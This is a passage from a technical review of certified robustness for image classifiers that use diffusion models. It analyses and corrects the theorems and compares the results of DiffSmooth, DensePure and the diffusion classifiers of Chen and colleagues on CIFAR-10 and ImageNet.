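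The assumption of a bounded score fails for the standard Gaussian, one of the simplest smooth distributions. If clean images followed a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, noisy images would follow the same distribution at every time. The score at x would be −x, whose norm grows without limit, so no constant C could bound it.

If C only had to cover typical points, where the score has length 55.4, C would be 111 and the corrected score term would be 13.1. The whole bound at σ = 0.25 would then be 27.7 + 27.7 + 13.1 = 68.5. For Gaussian data, the distances can also be computed exactly. The smoothing noise moves the image by 27.7. The random reverse process returns an image 35.1 from the original, which is further away than the noisy image, while the one-step estimate lies 24.8 away.

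Photographs are less favourable still, because they fill only a thin part of the space. As a simple model of this, Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, simulated a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in 40 directions and 0.01 in the other 3,032. The score at a typical point there has length about 5,500. C would have to be about 11,000, and the score term alone would be 1,300, nearly 12 times the diagonal of the cube. Stored photographs have no smooth density, because their pixels take only whole-number values.

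### Closeness to the original does not predict robustness

Yuezhang and Wei also measured the distance that the theorem bounds. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, using ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. They then purified the attacked images with 100 diffusion steps and compared the results with the clean originals. Of the three purification methods they used, the first ran only the reverse process, as in Theorem 1, the second added noise first, as DiffPure does, and the third followed a deterministic path.

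In the table, the compression rate is the distance between two nearby inputs after purification, divided by the distance between them before. Robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly when attack and defence use the same random numbers.

| Purification | Distance from the original after the attack | Distance after purification | Compression rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
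| Reverse process only | 1.15 | 3.08 | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| Noise, then reverse process | 1.08 | 3.64 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| Deterministic path | 1.08 | 2.81 | 0.281 | 10.9% |

All three methods left the image two to four times as far from the original as the attack had. For the first row, the theorem's upper bound without the score term is about 10.5 on this scale, more than three times the measured distance.

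The deterministic path ended closest to the original and was the least robust. Robustness followed the compression rate, not closeness to the original. With the random numbers fixed, nearby inputs all moved in almost the same direction and ended close together, so the classifier received nearly the same image each time. Theorem 1 confines each purified input to its own large ball, which only loosely limits the distance between two of them.

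The same experiments show how much of purification's apparent robustness came from randomness. With noise added first, accuracy under attack was 71.9% when the attacker and the defence drew different random numbers and 23.7% when they shared them. Purifiers without a certificate can also be attacked in other ways. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, built adversarial examples against one purifier that fooled others 80.4% of the time on average, with ℓ∞ changes of at most 4/255.

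### The one-step estimate and the posterior mean

Like the method of Carlini and colleagues, DiffSmooth calls the network once instead of running the reverse process. Theorem 2 relates the two approaches by comparing the one-step estimate x̂ with the posterior mean m, which is the average output of the reverse process started from z.

Let L be the expected squared error of the network's noise prediction at z:

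L = E[‖ε − ε_θ‖² | z]

The loss in the theorem is L times a constant that depends on the timestep, and after cancelling the constants the theorem reads ‖x̂ − m‖ ≤ s·L. It is easy to derive the inequality again. Subtracting the noising formula from the one-step formula gives

x̂ − x = s(ε − ε_θ).

Averaging over all clean images x that fit z turns the left side into x̂ − m. The length of an average is at most the average length, and the average length is at most the square root of the average square, so

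‖x̂ − m‖ ≤ s·E[‖ε − ε_θ‖ | z] ≤ s√L.

This bound contains √L where the printed theorem has L. The difference comes from a line in the full proof, in the appendix of Zhang et al., that equates the squared error in the noise with a multiple of the unsquared distance ‖x̂ − x‖.

The printed bound is true but looser than necessary when L is above 1, and it can be false when L is below 1. For example, if only one clean image fits z, s is 1, and the predicted noise is off by a distance of 0.5, then x̂ is 0.5 from m, but the printed bound is 0.25. The mistake in the bound rarely matters for images, because L sums over 3,072 values and exceeds 1 unless the average squared error per value is below 1/3072.

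A second problem affects the interpretation. Zhang and colleagues remark that x̂ approaches m as the loss becomes small or zero. But the loss stays above zero wherever several clean images fit the same noisy one, because L splits in the same way as the squared error of an image estimate:

L = V + ‖ε̄ − ε_θ‖²,

where ε̄ is the average noise given z and V is the spread of the possible noises around it. Since x̂ − m = s(ε̄ − ε_θ), the distance is exactly s√(L − V).

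In the earlier one-dimensional example, with data at +1 and −1 and noise of 0.5, a perfect network given a reading of 0.1 returns the posterior mean, 0.38, so its true distance from the posterior mean is zero. But L equals V, which is 3.42, so the printed bound is 1.71 and the corrected bound is 0.92. Both bounds are wide enough to include estimates on the wrong side of zero.

x̂ still approaches the posterior mean as the network's loss approaches its minimum. Training pushes the loss toward that minimum, so the theorem's message is sound. This doesn't guarantee that the posterior mean has the right label, though Zhang and colleagues argue that it does for images in regions of high density. In the example, the posterior mean of 0.38 lies between the two classes, where there are no data.

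The posterior mean also allows a simpler version of Theorem 1. The posterior mean equals z plus s² times the score of the noisy images at z, so its distance from x is at most ‖z − x‖ plus s² times the length of that score. This version uses the score at only one noise level and has no failure probability or reverse-noise term. For the standard Gaussian at σ = 0.25, it gives a bound of about 40, while the true distance is 24.8.

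### Which inputs return to the right class

Whether the classifier is right depends on the class of the denoised image more than on its distance from the original. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, analysed the class directly. They start from the distribution of images that the reverse process returns for an input z. By Bayes' rule its density at x′ is proportional to

p(x′)·exp(−‖x′ − z‖²/(2s²)),

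so an image is a likely result if it is common in the data and close to z.

They then replace the random process by an idealised purifier that always returns the densest point of this distribution. A clean image x beats another image x′ of a different class if its density is higher. Taking logarithms and expanding the squares turns this condition into

(z − x)·(x′ − x) < s² ln(p(x)/p(x′)) + ½‖x′ − x‖².

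For each x′, the inputs z that satisfy this condition form a half-space. For a fixed x, the inputs that satisfy it for every x′ of another class form the intersection of these half-spaces, which is convex. The union of these convex sets over all images x of the right class is exactly the set of inputs that the idealised purifier returns to that class.

Suppose x and x′ are 2 apart. If they are equally common, the boundary between them lies halfway, at a distance of 1 from x. If x′ is ten times as common and s = 0.5, the boundary moves to 0.71. At s = 1 it moves to −0.15, past x, so the purifier turns the unaltered image x into x′. With stronger noise, the result depends more on how common an image is and less on how near it is.

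A union of sets can be much larger than any one of them. Even if an attacker pushes x far away and the purifier returns a different picture, the label stays correct as long as that picture belongs to the same class. This is an advantage over Theorem 1, which requires the result to stay near the original.

The analysis gives no certified radius, however, because nobody knows the density p of photographs, and Xiao and colleagues note that finding the largest ball inside such a union is typically NP-hard. The idealised purifier also differs from a real one, because it returns the densest point instead of a random sample. If one cat picture has probability 0.2 and eight dog pictures have 0.1 each, the densest point is the cat, but a random sample is a dog 80% of the time.

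Xiao and colleagues also compare the results of the exact reverse process with those of the process a trained network runs. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, equals an integral of the network's squared score errors. They allow the network's score to grow in proportion to the length of x, as a Gaussian's score does.

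### Voting inside each noisy copy

Their method, DensePure, estimates the most likely class of the reverse process by voting. For each noisy copy of the input, it runs a shortened, 10-step reverse process 40 times with different random numbers, classifies the 40 results and takes the majority label. This label is the copy's single vote in the usual certification procedure. The certificate still holds because all these steps are part of the base classifier, which may be random.

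The inner vote amplifies a weak majority. If 60% of the runs for a noisy copy give the right label, the majority of 40 runs is right with probability about 0.87. If only 40% do, the probability drops to about 0.07. The vote therefore helps if more than half of the runs are right for most noisy copies.

Xiao and colleagues compared DensePure with their own rerun of the one-step method, using the same diffusion models and classifiers. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

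| Method | CIFAR-10, r = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, r = 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 0.5 | ImageNet, r = 1.0 | ImageNet, r = 1.5 | ImageNet, r = 2.0 | ImageNet, r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 56.2 | 31.0 | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| DensePure | 64.6 | 37.4 | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |

The largest gain is 11.2 points, at radius 2.0 on ImageNet. More reverse steps raised certified accuracy with voting and lowered it without. Xiao and colleagues suspect that extra steps make images sharper but also add randomness, which sometimes moves an image into the wrong class.

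Xiao and colleagues' method needs up to 400 network calls for each noisy copy, while the one-step method needs one. They describe this extra computation as the main limitation and report that a setting with fewer calls, using 2 steps and 10 runs, still gives useful certificates.

### Local smoothing, step by step

DiffSmooth moves the inner vote from the denoiser to the classifier, which runs much faster. Denoising the 10,000 noisy copies of one ImageNet image took Zhang and colleagues 553 seconds on one graphics card, and classifying the results once with a ResNet-50 took 11 seconds.

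The classifier F in DiffSmooth is one that its developers trained on noisy images. Such classifiers are more stable than ordinary ones, but they do badly on denoised images, which are blurry and contain no noise. DiffSmooth therefore gives the classifier the kind of input it learned from:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input, as in ordinary smoothing.
2. Denoise this copy with a single call of the diffusion network.
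3. Make m versions of the denoised image, each with fresh, weaker noise of standard deviation σ′, which is at most σ.
4. Apply F to all m versions and average the class probabilities. The top class is this copy's vote.
5. Repeat with new copies, count the votes and compute the radius as σΦ⁻¹ of the lower bound on p_A.

The formula for the radius contains σ but not σ′, because steps 2 to 4 all belong to the base classifier. The inner noise doesn't have to be random. The conference slides of Zhang and colleagues describe a program that uses m fixed noise patterns, and they list non-Gaussian noise as future work.

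The motivation for local smoothing is that denoised copies of the same image lie near each other, so a classifier that is stable over small distances should give them the same label. Theorem 1 is too loose to prove this. It allows a distance of 27.7 at σ = 0.25, while smoothing around a denoised image with σ′ = 0.25 guarantees a stable label only within a distance of less than 1 on the 0-to-1 scale. The evidence that local smoothing works comes from experiments.

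### Results

Zhang and colleagues' headline result is a rise in certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5, from 36.0% to 53.0%. The large BEiT classifier reached 53.0% after 30 rounds of training on noisy images. The same classifier reached 36.0% at σ = 0.5 with neither the denoiser nor local smoothing. Their main comparison lists 38.4% for that classifier, the best earlier figure there, which makes the gain 14.6 points.

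The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on ImageNet, with the best noise level at each radius.

| Classifier and method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise, alone | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 | 10.4 |
| The same with DiffSmooth | 57.8 | 44.2 | 36.8 | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| BEiT trained on noise, alone | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
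| The same with a denoiser, no local smoothing | 60.2 | 43.8 | 31.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
| Ordinary BEiT with a denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| BEiT trained on noise, with DiffSmooth | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

DensePure had already reported 54.6% at radius 1.5 and was ahead of DiffSmooth at every radius in the table, but Zhang and colleagues left it out of the comparison because it needs so much computation. The test conditions must have differed, since the one-step method scored 47.0% at radius 1.5 when rerun in the DensePure experiments, while Carlini and colleagues had reported 38.1%. DiffSmooth improves on the published 38.1% by 14.9 points, and DensePure improves on its own rerun by 7.6. At radius 2.0, DensePure has the larger gain, 11.2 points to DiffSmooth's 8.1.

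Zhang and colleagues tested DiffSmooth with a ResNet-110 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. They used classifiers that others had trained, either with plain noise or, as Salman and colleagues did, with adversarial examples.

| ResNet-110 and method | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with a denoiser | 62.0 | 45.8 | 32.6 | 25.0 | 11.0 | 4.2 |
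| Trained on noise, alone | 60.0 | 42.8 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| The same with DiffSmooth | 67.2 | 59.2 | 47.0 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 16.4 |
| Trained on adversarial examples, alone | 66.8 | 57.2 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| The same with DiffSmooth | 72.0 | 62.8 | 51.2 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| Adversarial examples and extra images, alone | 71.4 | 63.2 | 52.6 | 39.4 | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| The same with DiffSmooth | 76.2 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 43.6 | 31.4 | 21.6 |
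| Several networks voting together | 70.6 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 38.8 | 30.4 | 19.8 |

DiffSmooth added less to classifiers that were better to begin with. At radius 0.5 it added 16.4 points to the classifier trained on plain noise, 5.6 to the one trained on adversarial examples, and 2.4 to the one also trained on extra images. The last gain is 12 of the 500 test images, which is close to what chance could produce.

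Zhang and colleagues write that DiffSmooth beats every earlier method at every radius. On CIFAR-10 this holds only with the extra images. Without them, the voting networks reach 52.4% at radius 0.75 and DiffSmooth reaches 51.2%. DiffSmooth also had more chances to score well, because each of its entries is the best result over nine combinations of σ and σ′ for each classifier, while the classifiers on their own had only three values of σ.

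### What the ablations show

Zhang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to find out which part matters. Without local smoothing, classifiers trained on noise did worse with the denoiser than without it. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 29.6% without local smoothing and 48.2% with it. When both received denoised images, an ordinary BEiT had higher certified accuracy at radius 0.5 than a noise-trained BEiT, 71.1% compared with 60.2%.

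Without the denoiser, local smoothing either didn't help or reduced accuracy, because it adds noise to an already noisy copy. For a ResNet-50 trained at σ = 0.5, accuracy at r = 0 fell from 56.8% to 32.0% with an inner noise of 0.25 and to 2.2% with 0.5. Two rounds of noise at σ = 0.5 combine to σ ≈ 0.71, well above the classifier's training level.

The best inner noise strength depends on the radius. For BEiT at σ = 1.0, an inner noise of 0.12 gave a certified accuracy of 62.2% at r = 0 and 18.6% at r = 3.0, while an inner noise of 1.0 gave 50.8% and 24.8%. Stronger inner noise makes the votes more uniform but preserves less of the picture.

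The denoised images still differ somewhat from clean ones. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues added slightly more inner noise than the classifier was trained on, 0.03 more on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 or 0.02 more on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50, this raised the average certified radius in nine of twelve settings and lowered it in two, and each change was less than 0.07.

More inner copies always helped, though five worked nearly as well as more. On ImageNet, going from one inner copy to 21 raised the total time per image from 564 to 776 seconds. On CIFAR-10, where denoising is a smaller share of the work, the time rose proportionally more, from 97 to 240 seconds.

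Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods with the same number of classifier calls. On ImageNet each method used 10,000, which for DiffSmooth meant 2,000 noisy copies with five inner copies each. With BEiT, DiffSmooth certified 75.6% at radius 0.5, compared with 71.1% for the one-step method. At radius 1.5 it certified 40.1%, compared with 38.1%, so most of the headline gain disappeared.

The number of samples explains much of this drop. With 2,000 copies, no certified radius can exceed 2.7σ, which is 1.35 at σ = 0.5. A radius of 1.5 then requires σ = 1.0, where the noisy copies are much harder to classify. With 10,000 copies, the limit at σ = 0.5 is 1.6, just high enough to allow the 53.0% at radius 1.5. A comparison at equal computing time would also favor DiffSmooth more, because it made a fifth as many denoiser calls as the one-step method, and those calls take most of the time.

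## Classifying with the diffusion model itself: Chen et al.

DiffSmooth and DensePure pass each cleaned image to a separate classifier, and on CIFAR-10 most of the improvement over earlier denoisers came from that classifier. Chen and colleagues classified images without a separate classifier, using the fact that a diffusion model trained with class labels denoises a picture of a cat better when it receives the label "cat".

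Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) first presented the theorem and the experiments in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier*. The later version of the paper, retitled *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, keeps both and adds an assumption that the proof needs.

### The reconstruction error as a score

A class-conditional diffusion network takes a noisy image, its noise level and a class label y, and estimates the clean image. Chen and colleagues write the noisy image without the shrinking factor, as x_t = x + σ_t·ε with pixels between 0 and 1, and the estimate as h(x_t, σ_t, y). The diffusion classifier then works as follows:

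1. Add noise to the image x at T different levels σ_t.
2. For each class y, denoise every noisy copy with the label y and measure the squared distance from x.
3. Average these errors over the noise levels with weights w_t. The negative of this average is the class's score.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities.

With D colour values, the average squared error per value at level t is

e_t,y(x) = E‖h(x + σ_t·ε, σ_t, y) − x‖² / D

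and the score and the probability of class y are

s_y(x) = −(1/T) Σ_t w_t·e_t,y(x)

DC(x)_y = exp(s_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(s_k(x)).

The justification is Bayes' rule. If all classes are equally common, the probability of class y given x is proportional to p(x|y), the density of x among images of that class. Nobody can compute this density, but diffusion models come with a lower limit on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

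log p(x|y) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t·E‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x‖².

The classifier uses the lower bound in place of the density, a substitution that is exact only if the bound is equally loose for every class. Dividing by D and T makes the probabilities more equal but doesn't change which class is most probable.

Suppose each value in the earlier one-dimensional example, +1 and −1, is its own class. A perfect network given the label "+1" always returns 1, whatever the noisy reading, because the class contains no other value. The errors are therefore (1 − x)² for "+1" and (1 + x)² for "−1", so the classifier answers "+1" whenever x > 0, which puts the boundary halfway between the classes. Each prediction is conditioned on a single class, so it is never a blurry average of the two.

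In practice, the classifier works better with weights other than those the theory gives. The ELBO weights are w_t = (σ_t+1 − σ_t)/σ_t+1³, so for steps of equal width a noise level of 0.01 gets a million times the weight of a level of 1. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, a diffusion classifier with these weights had an accuracy of 44.5%. Equal weights raised it to 85.8%, and the weights used to train the network raised it to 94.9%. Very low noise levels help little in choosing a label, because the image is almost intact and the network reconstructs it about equally well with any label. The scores that classify best are therefore not estimates of the likelihood, although they are derived from one. The proof still applies to them because it holds for any weights.

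### How fast the diffusion classifier can change

The diffusion classifier averages over Gaussian noise, but it applies the exponential after averaging, so it is not a smoothed classifier in the sense of g. The radius theorem of Cohen and colleagues therefore does not apply to it. However, each error e_t,y is an average over noise, and Chen and colleagues bound its slope.

They assume that the network's output lies between 0 and 1, which a program can ensure by clipping it. The first version of the paper used this fact without assuming it. The squared error per colour value then also lies between 0 and 1. If x entered the error only through the noisy copy, the weak law of randomized smoothing would limit the slope to 0.40/σ_t. But x is also the image that the network has to reproduce, so the gradient has a second part:

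∇e_t,y(x) = (1/D)·( (1/σ_t)·E[‖h − x‖²·ε] − 2E[h − x] ).

In the second part, every component of h − x lies between −1 and 1, so the average of h − x has length at most √D. This part therefore adds at most 2/√D to the slope, or 0.036 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Theorem 3.1 combines such bounds for all noise levels and passes them through the exponential:

|DC(x + δ)_y − DC(x)_y| ≤ (1/(2√2))·(1/T) Σ_t (w_t/σ_t)·(√(2/π) + 2/√D)·‖δ‖.

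If the leading class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the certified radius is their gap divided by twice the Lipschitz constant:

R = √2·T·(p_A − p_B) / ((√(2/π) + 2/√D)·Σ_t w_t/σ_t).

Even with p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, Chen and colleagues find that R cannot exceed 0.39. They measured an average of 0.156.

They compare 0.39 with 1.253, the largest radius that the weak law can certify. The comparison favors smoothing in two ways. First, the 1.253 limit is for σ = 1, and it falls to 0.31 at σ = 0.25. Second, the 1.253 is calculated with a constant half as large as the one in Theorem 3.1. With the larger constant, Salman and colleagues put the limit at ½√(π/2), or 0.63, for σ = 1.

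### Checking the proof

Three steps in the proof of Theorem 3.1 need correcting, and the corrections partly cancel.

Chen and colleagues use too small a constant when they bound the slope of the probabilities from the slope of the scores. The probability p_y changes with its own score at the rate p_y(1 − p_y) and with the score of another class k at the rate −p_y·p_k. If no score has a slope above G, the slope of p_y is at most G times the sum of the absolute values of these rates, which is 2p_y(1 − p_y) and therefore at most 1/2. Chen and colleagues instead use the square root of the sum of the squares, whose maximum is 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354. With two classes at probability 1/2 each, the rates are 1/4 and −1/4. If one score rises at rate G in some direction while the other falls at rate G, p_y changes at rate G/2, which exceeds their bound of about 0.354G.

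The constant √(2/π) comes from Salman and colleagues. Half of it, 1/√(2π), is enough here because the squared error per colour value lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues derive this smaller constant themselves, in an appendix about ordinary smoothing.

The printed derivative of the squared error, 2(h − x)/σ_t, has the wrong sign and an extra factor of 1/σ_t. The calculation gives −2(h − x). In the one-dimensional example, the error for "+1" is (1 − x)², whose slope at x = 0 is −2, but the printed formula gives +4 when σ_t = 0.5. The wrong sign does not affect a bound on the derivative's length, but the extra factor makes the bound too large when σ_t is below 1 and too small when it is above 1.

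With all three corrections, the Lipschitz constant becomes

½·(1/T) Σ_t w_t·(1/(σ_t√(2π)) + 2/√D).

The table gives what a noise level with weight 1 contributes to the two sums for CIFAR-10.

| Noise level σ_t | Theorem 3.1 as printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.179 | 0.816 |
| 1 | 0.295 | 0.218 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.028 |

Below a noise level of about 5.3, the corrected contribution is smaller than the printed one, so the theorem is true but somewhat loose. Above that level, the printed contribution is too small. Diffusion schedules reach such levels because their last step has to hide the image completely in noise. But the low noise levels dominate the sum unless the weights strongly favour heavy noise, so the conclusion still holds for the usual choices of weights. If all the weight lies on noise levels up to 1, the correction raises the largest possible radius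 from 0.39 to between 0.53 and 0.58.

The dependence on dimension also survives. The term 2/√D shrinks as images grow, and the other term doesn't contain D at all.

### Why the certified radii are so small

The limit of 0.39 depends on the scale of the weights. Halving every weight halves the Lipschitz constant, so the largest possible radius doubles. But halving the weights also halves the gaps between scores and moves the probabilities closer together, which makes p_A = 1 even harder to approach.

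Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by certifying the scores directly. If no score has a slope above G, the leading class keeps its lead within a distance of

R = (s_A − s_B)/(2G).

The scale of the weights cancels in this formula, which also doesn't need the faulty step through the exponential. Its radius is never smaller than the one from the corrected formula for probabilities, because p_A − p_B is at most half the gap between the scores.

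The radii are small because denoising errors are small. Suppose that at σ = 0.25 the right label gives a squared error of 0.004 per colour value and the runner-up gives 0.005. The wrong label raises the error by a quarter, but the gap is only 0.001. The corrected slope limit is 0.40/0.25 + 0.036 = 1.63, so the certified radius is 0.001/3.26 = 0.0003. The bound allows for a network whose error could vary anywhere between 0 and 1. The radius would reach the 0.31 that the weak law permits only if the gap were close to 1.

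The measured radii are consistent with this. The average certified radius was 0.0002 with the usual weights and 0.009 with equal weights. Reaching 0.156 required setting the weights to zero at all noise levels up to 0.5, which removes the steepest terms from the sum. That radius therefore belongs to a different classifier from the one with 94.9% accuracy, and Chen and colleagues give no accuracy for the modified classifier. They also point out that this change may reduce the true robust radius while raising the certified one, because the classifier then uses only very noisy images. Correcting the constants would at most double the 0.156, to about 0.31.

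Chen and colleagues searched for the steepest slope of the classifier's probabilities on CIFAR-10 and found none above 0.02. That is far below the proven limit, but the search doesn't prove that no steeper slope exists. The distance within which the prediction cannot change also depends on the gap between the top two probabilities. Two classes whose scores differ by 0.001 have probabilities of 0.50025 and 0.49975, and dividing that gap by twice 0.02 gives a distance of 0.0125.

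They leave a counterpart of the strong law for the diffusion classifier to future work. The half-space argument that proves the strong law gives one for the reconstruction errors. An error with the value e can change at a rate of at most

φ(Φ⁻¹(e))/σ + 2√(e/D).

In the example above, this limits the slopes to 0.050 for the right class and 0.060 for the runner-up, compared with 1.63 before. The certified radius grows thirtyfold, from 0.0003 to about 0.009, but is still less than a fiftieth of the radius of 0.5 at which papers usually compare defences.

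### The likelihood of a noisy image

To get larger radii, Chen and colleagues returned to averaging votes under noise, where the strong law applies directly. This needs a base classifier that can label a noisy copy x_τ = x + σ_τ·ε. The plain diffusion classifier cannot do this well, because it would measure how closely the network reproduces the noise along with the picture. They therefore derived a lower bound on log p(x_τ|y), the log density of the noisy image itself. In outline:

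1. Continue adding noise to x_τ in small steps until nothing of the picture is left. This gives a chain x_τ+1, x_τ+2, … up to x_T, whose distribution q is known exactly.
2. Write p(x_τ|y) as an average over such chains of the ratio between the network's probability for the chain and q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so taking the logarithm inside gives a lower bound.
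3. Use Bayes' rule to turn every forward step of q into a backward step that knows where the chain started. The leftover factors cancel from one step to the next.
4. Each remaining term compares two Gaussian distributions for x_t given x_t+1: the true backward step and the network's backward step with the label y. Up to constants, their divergence is the squared distance between their means, multiplied by a weight.

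The result is

log p(x_τ|y) ≥ C − Σ_t w_t^(τ)·E‖m_t − μ_t(y)‖²,

where the sum runs over the noise levels above σ_τ and

m_t = ((σ_t+1² − σ_t²)·x_τ + (σ_t² − σ_τ²)·x_t+1) / (σ_t+1² − σ_τ²)

μ_t(y) = ((σ_t+1² − σ_t²)·h(x_t+1, σ_t+1, y) + σ_t²·x_t+1) / σ_t+1²

w_t^(τ) = (σ_t+1² − σ_τ²) / (2(σ_t² − σ_τ²)(σ_t+1² − σ_t²)).

The true mean m_t lies between the noisy input x_τ and the noisier x_t+1. The network's mean μ_t(y) lies between x_t+1 and the network's estimate of the clean image. When σ_τ = 0, the distance between the two means reduces to the ordinary reconstruction error.

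The printed theorem starts the sum at t = τ, where the weight would divide by zero, but the algorithm correctly starts one step later. Chen and colleagues also treat the last backward step, from x_{τ+1} to x_τ, as a constant, although the network's mean for that step depends on the class. That step's influence disappears as the steps become finer.

In the one-dimensional example, let σ_τ = 0.5 and x_τ = 1.2, and take a step with σ_t = 0.8, σ_t+1 = 1 and x_t+1 = 0.9. The true mean is (0.36 × 1.2 + 0.39 × 0.9)/0.75 = 1.044. The network's mean is 0.936 with the label "+1" and 0.216 with the label "−1". The step's penalty is the squared difference from the true mean multiplied by a weight of 2.67, which gives 0.03 for "+1" and 1.83 for "−1". The average difference between the two penalties, summed over many fine steps, is 9.6. This equals 2 × 1.2/0.5², the logarithm of the true ratio of the two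 densities, so the bound is equally loose for both classes here.

Chen and colleagues use these penalties as scores in a classifier they call the Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier, or EPNDC. Certification follows the usual procedure, with EPNDC classifying the noisy samples, so the certificate doesn't rely on the ELBO. A loose bound or a badly chosen weight can only reduce accuracy.

The derived weights reduce accuracy. At σ = 0.25, EPNDC with these weights classified 67.5% of 512 CIFAR-10 images correctly. Dropping every term with σ_t up to 1 raised this to 82.8%. A likely cause is the random noise added since x_τ, which the true mean m_t contains. Just above σ_τ, this noise is large compared with any difference between classes, and the formula gives those steps the largest weights. Chen and colleagues tried to learn better weights but found the errors too variable, and they regard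 deriving the best ones as infeasible.

### An ensemble for the price of one network call

Their second classifier for noisy images, the Approximated Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier or APNDC, replaces the noisy target by a clean one. It first denoises x_τ with a single call that uses no label, which gives x̂. It then scores each class by

−Σ_t w_t·‖h(x_t, σ_t, y) − x̂‖²,

again summing only over noise levels above σ_τ. Because these terms have the same form as the training loss, the program can use the network's training weights. The weighting problem of EPNDC disappears.

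APNDC approximates the true backward step, which depends on x_τ, by the backward step for a chain that started from the clean image x̂. The resulting sum is a lower bound on a different quantity, the average log density of the noisy images produced by adding fresh noise of strength σ_τ to x̂.

This is why Chen and colleagues call APNDC an ensemble of EPNDCs. Building such an ensemble directly would require drawing many noisy versions of x̂, scoring each with its own set of network calls and averaging the scores. But adding noise of strength σ_τ and then more noise up to σ_t gives the same distribution as adding noise of strength σ_t at once, so one set of calls estimates the average over all the versions. The only extra call is the one that produces x̂.

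The equivalence is looser than the name suggests. It holds only if the noise for x_t is added to x̂, as in the derivation and the appendix. Elsewhere Chen and colleagues write that their method adds it to x_τ, which they use to distinguish APNDC from denoising the image and running the plain diffusion classifier on the result. The averaged density also belongs to images near x̂, so a wrong x̂ skews the result of every member of the ensemble in the same way.

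In the one-dimensional example, the two classifiers agree on every vote because both output "+1" whenever x_τ is positive. At x = 1 and σ = 0.5, the vote share is 0.977 and the certified radius is 1.0, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. Averaging helps only when the network or the data are more complex than in this example.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues certified 512 test images with the 55-million-parameter EDM network of Karras and colleagues, using 10,000 noisy copies per image. T′ is the number of noise levels at which the program evaluates the errors. The figures for the two methods with a separate classifier come from the DensePure experiments. All figures are percentages, and the r = 0 column shows accuracy at σ = 0.25.

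| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising, separate classifier | 88.0 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 41.6 | 31.0 |
| DensePure | 87.6 | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| Denoising, then the plain diffusion classifier | 87.5 | 68.8 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 25.6 |
| EPNDC, T′ = 100 | 89.1 | 77.4 | 60.0 | 35.7 | 24.4 |
| APNDC, T′ = 100 | 89.5 | 80.7 | 68.8 | 50.8 | 35.2 |
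| APNDC, T′ = 1000 | 91.2 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | 38.2 |

APNDC has the highest certified accuracy at the three smaller radii. It leads DensePure by 5.6, 6.1 and 4.1 points, or 29, 31 and 21 images out of 512. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead at 0.75 could be chance. The voting networks that Chen and colleagues also list reached 52.4% at 0.75, about 11 images behind APNDC, and 38.8% at 1.0, slightly ahead of it. The voting networks and APNDC used only CIFAR-10 images, while DensePure's classifier was trained on a much larger collection.

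One-step denoising looks weaker in this table than in the work of Carlini and colleagues, whose fine-tuned ViT certified 65.5% of all 10,000 test images at radius 0.5. APNDC certifies 5.2 points more than that, and 14.5 points more than the table's figure for one-step denoising.

A better diffusion model explains little of the gain. Chen and colleagues put the same EDM network in front of a Wide-ResNet and certified 59.8% at radius 0.5, nearly 11 points less than APNDC. The baseline in the third row uses the diffusion model for both denoising and classifying. APNDC also compares reconstructions with a denoised image, but it beats this baseline by 17.6 points at radius 0.5. EPNDC beats the baseline at 0.25 and 0.5 but loses to it at 0.75 and 1.0, so the exact bound alone does not clearly improve on the simple recipe.

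APNDC was at a disadvantage because it used 10,000 copies, while most earlier methods used 100,000. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.75 is 3σ, and certifying it with 10,000 copies allows only three wrong votes. More than half of the test images met this limit, and some that just missed it might have reached the radius with 100,000 copies.

Chen and colleagues still recommend the plain diffusion classifier over EPNDC and APNDC. It also uses lightly disturbed copies of the image, which helps accuracy, while the strongly disturbed copies hide the attacker's changes. They consider it the most robust of the three, but its certified radius is the smallest by far, so the proofs don't support this ranking.

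### Results on ImageNet at 64 × 64

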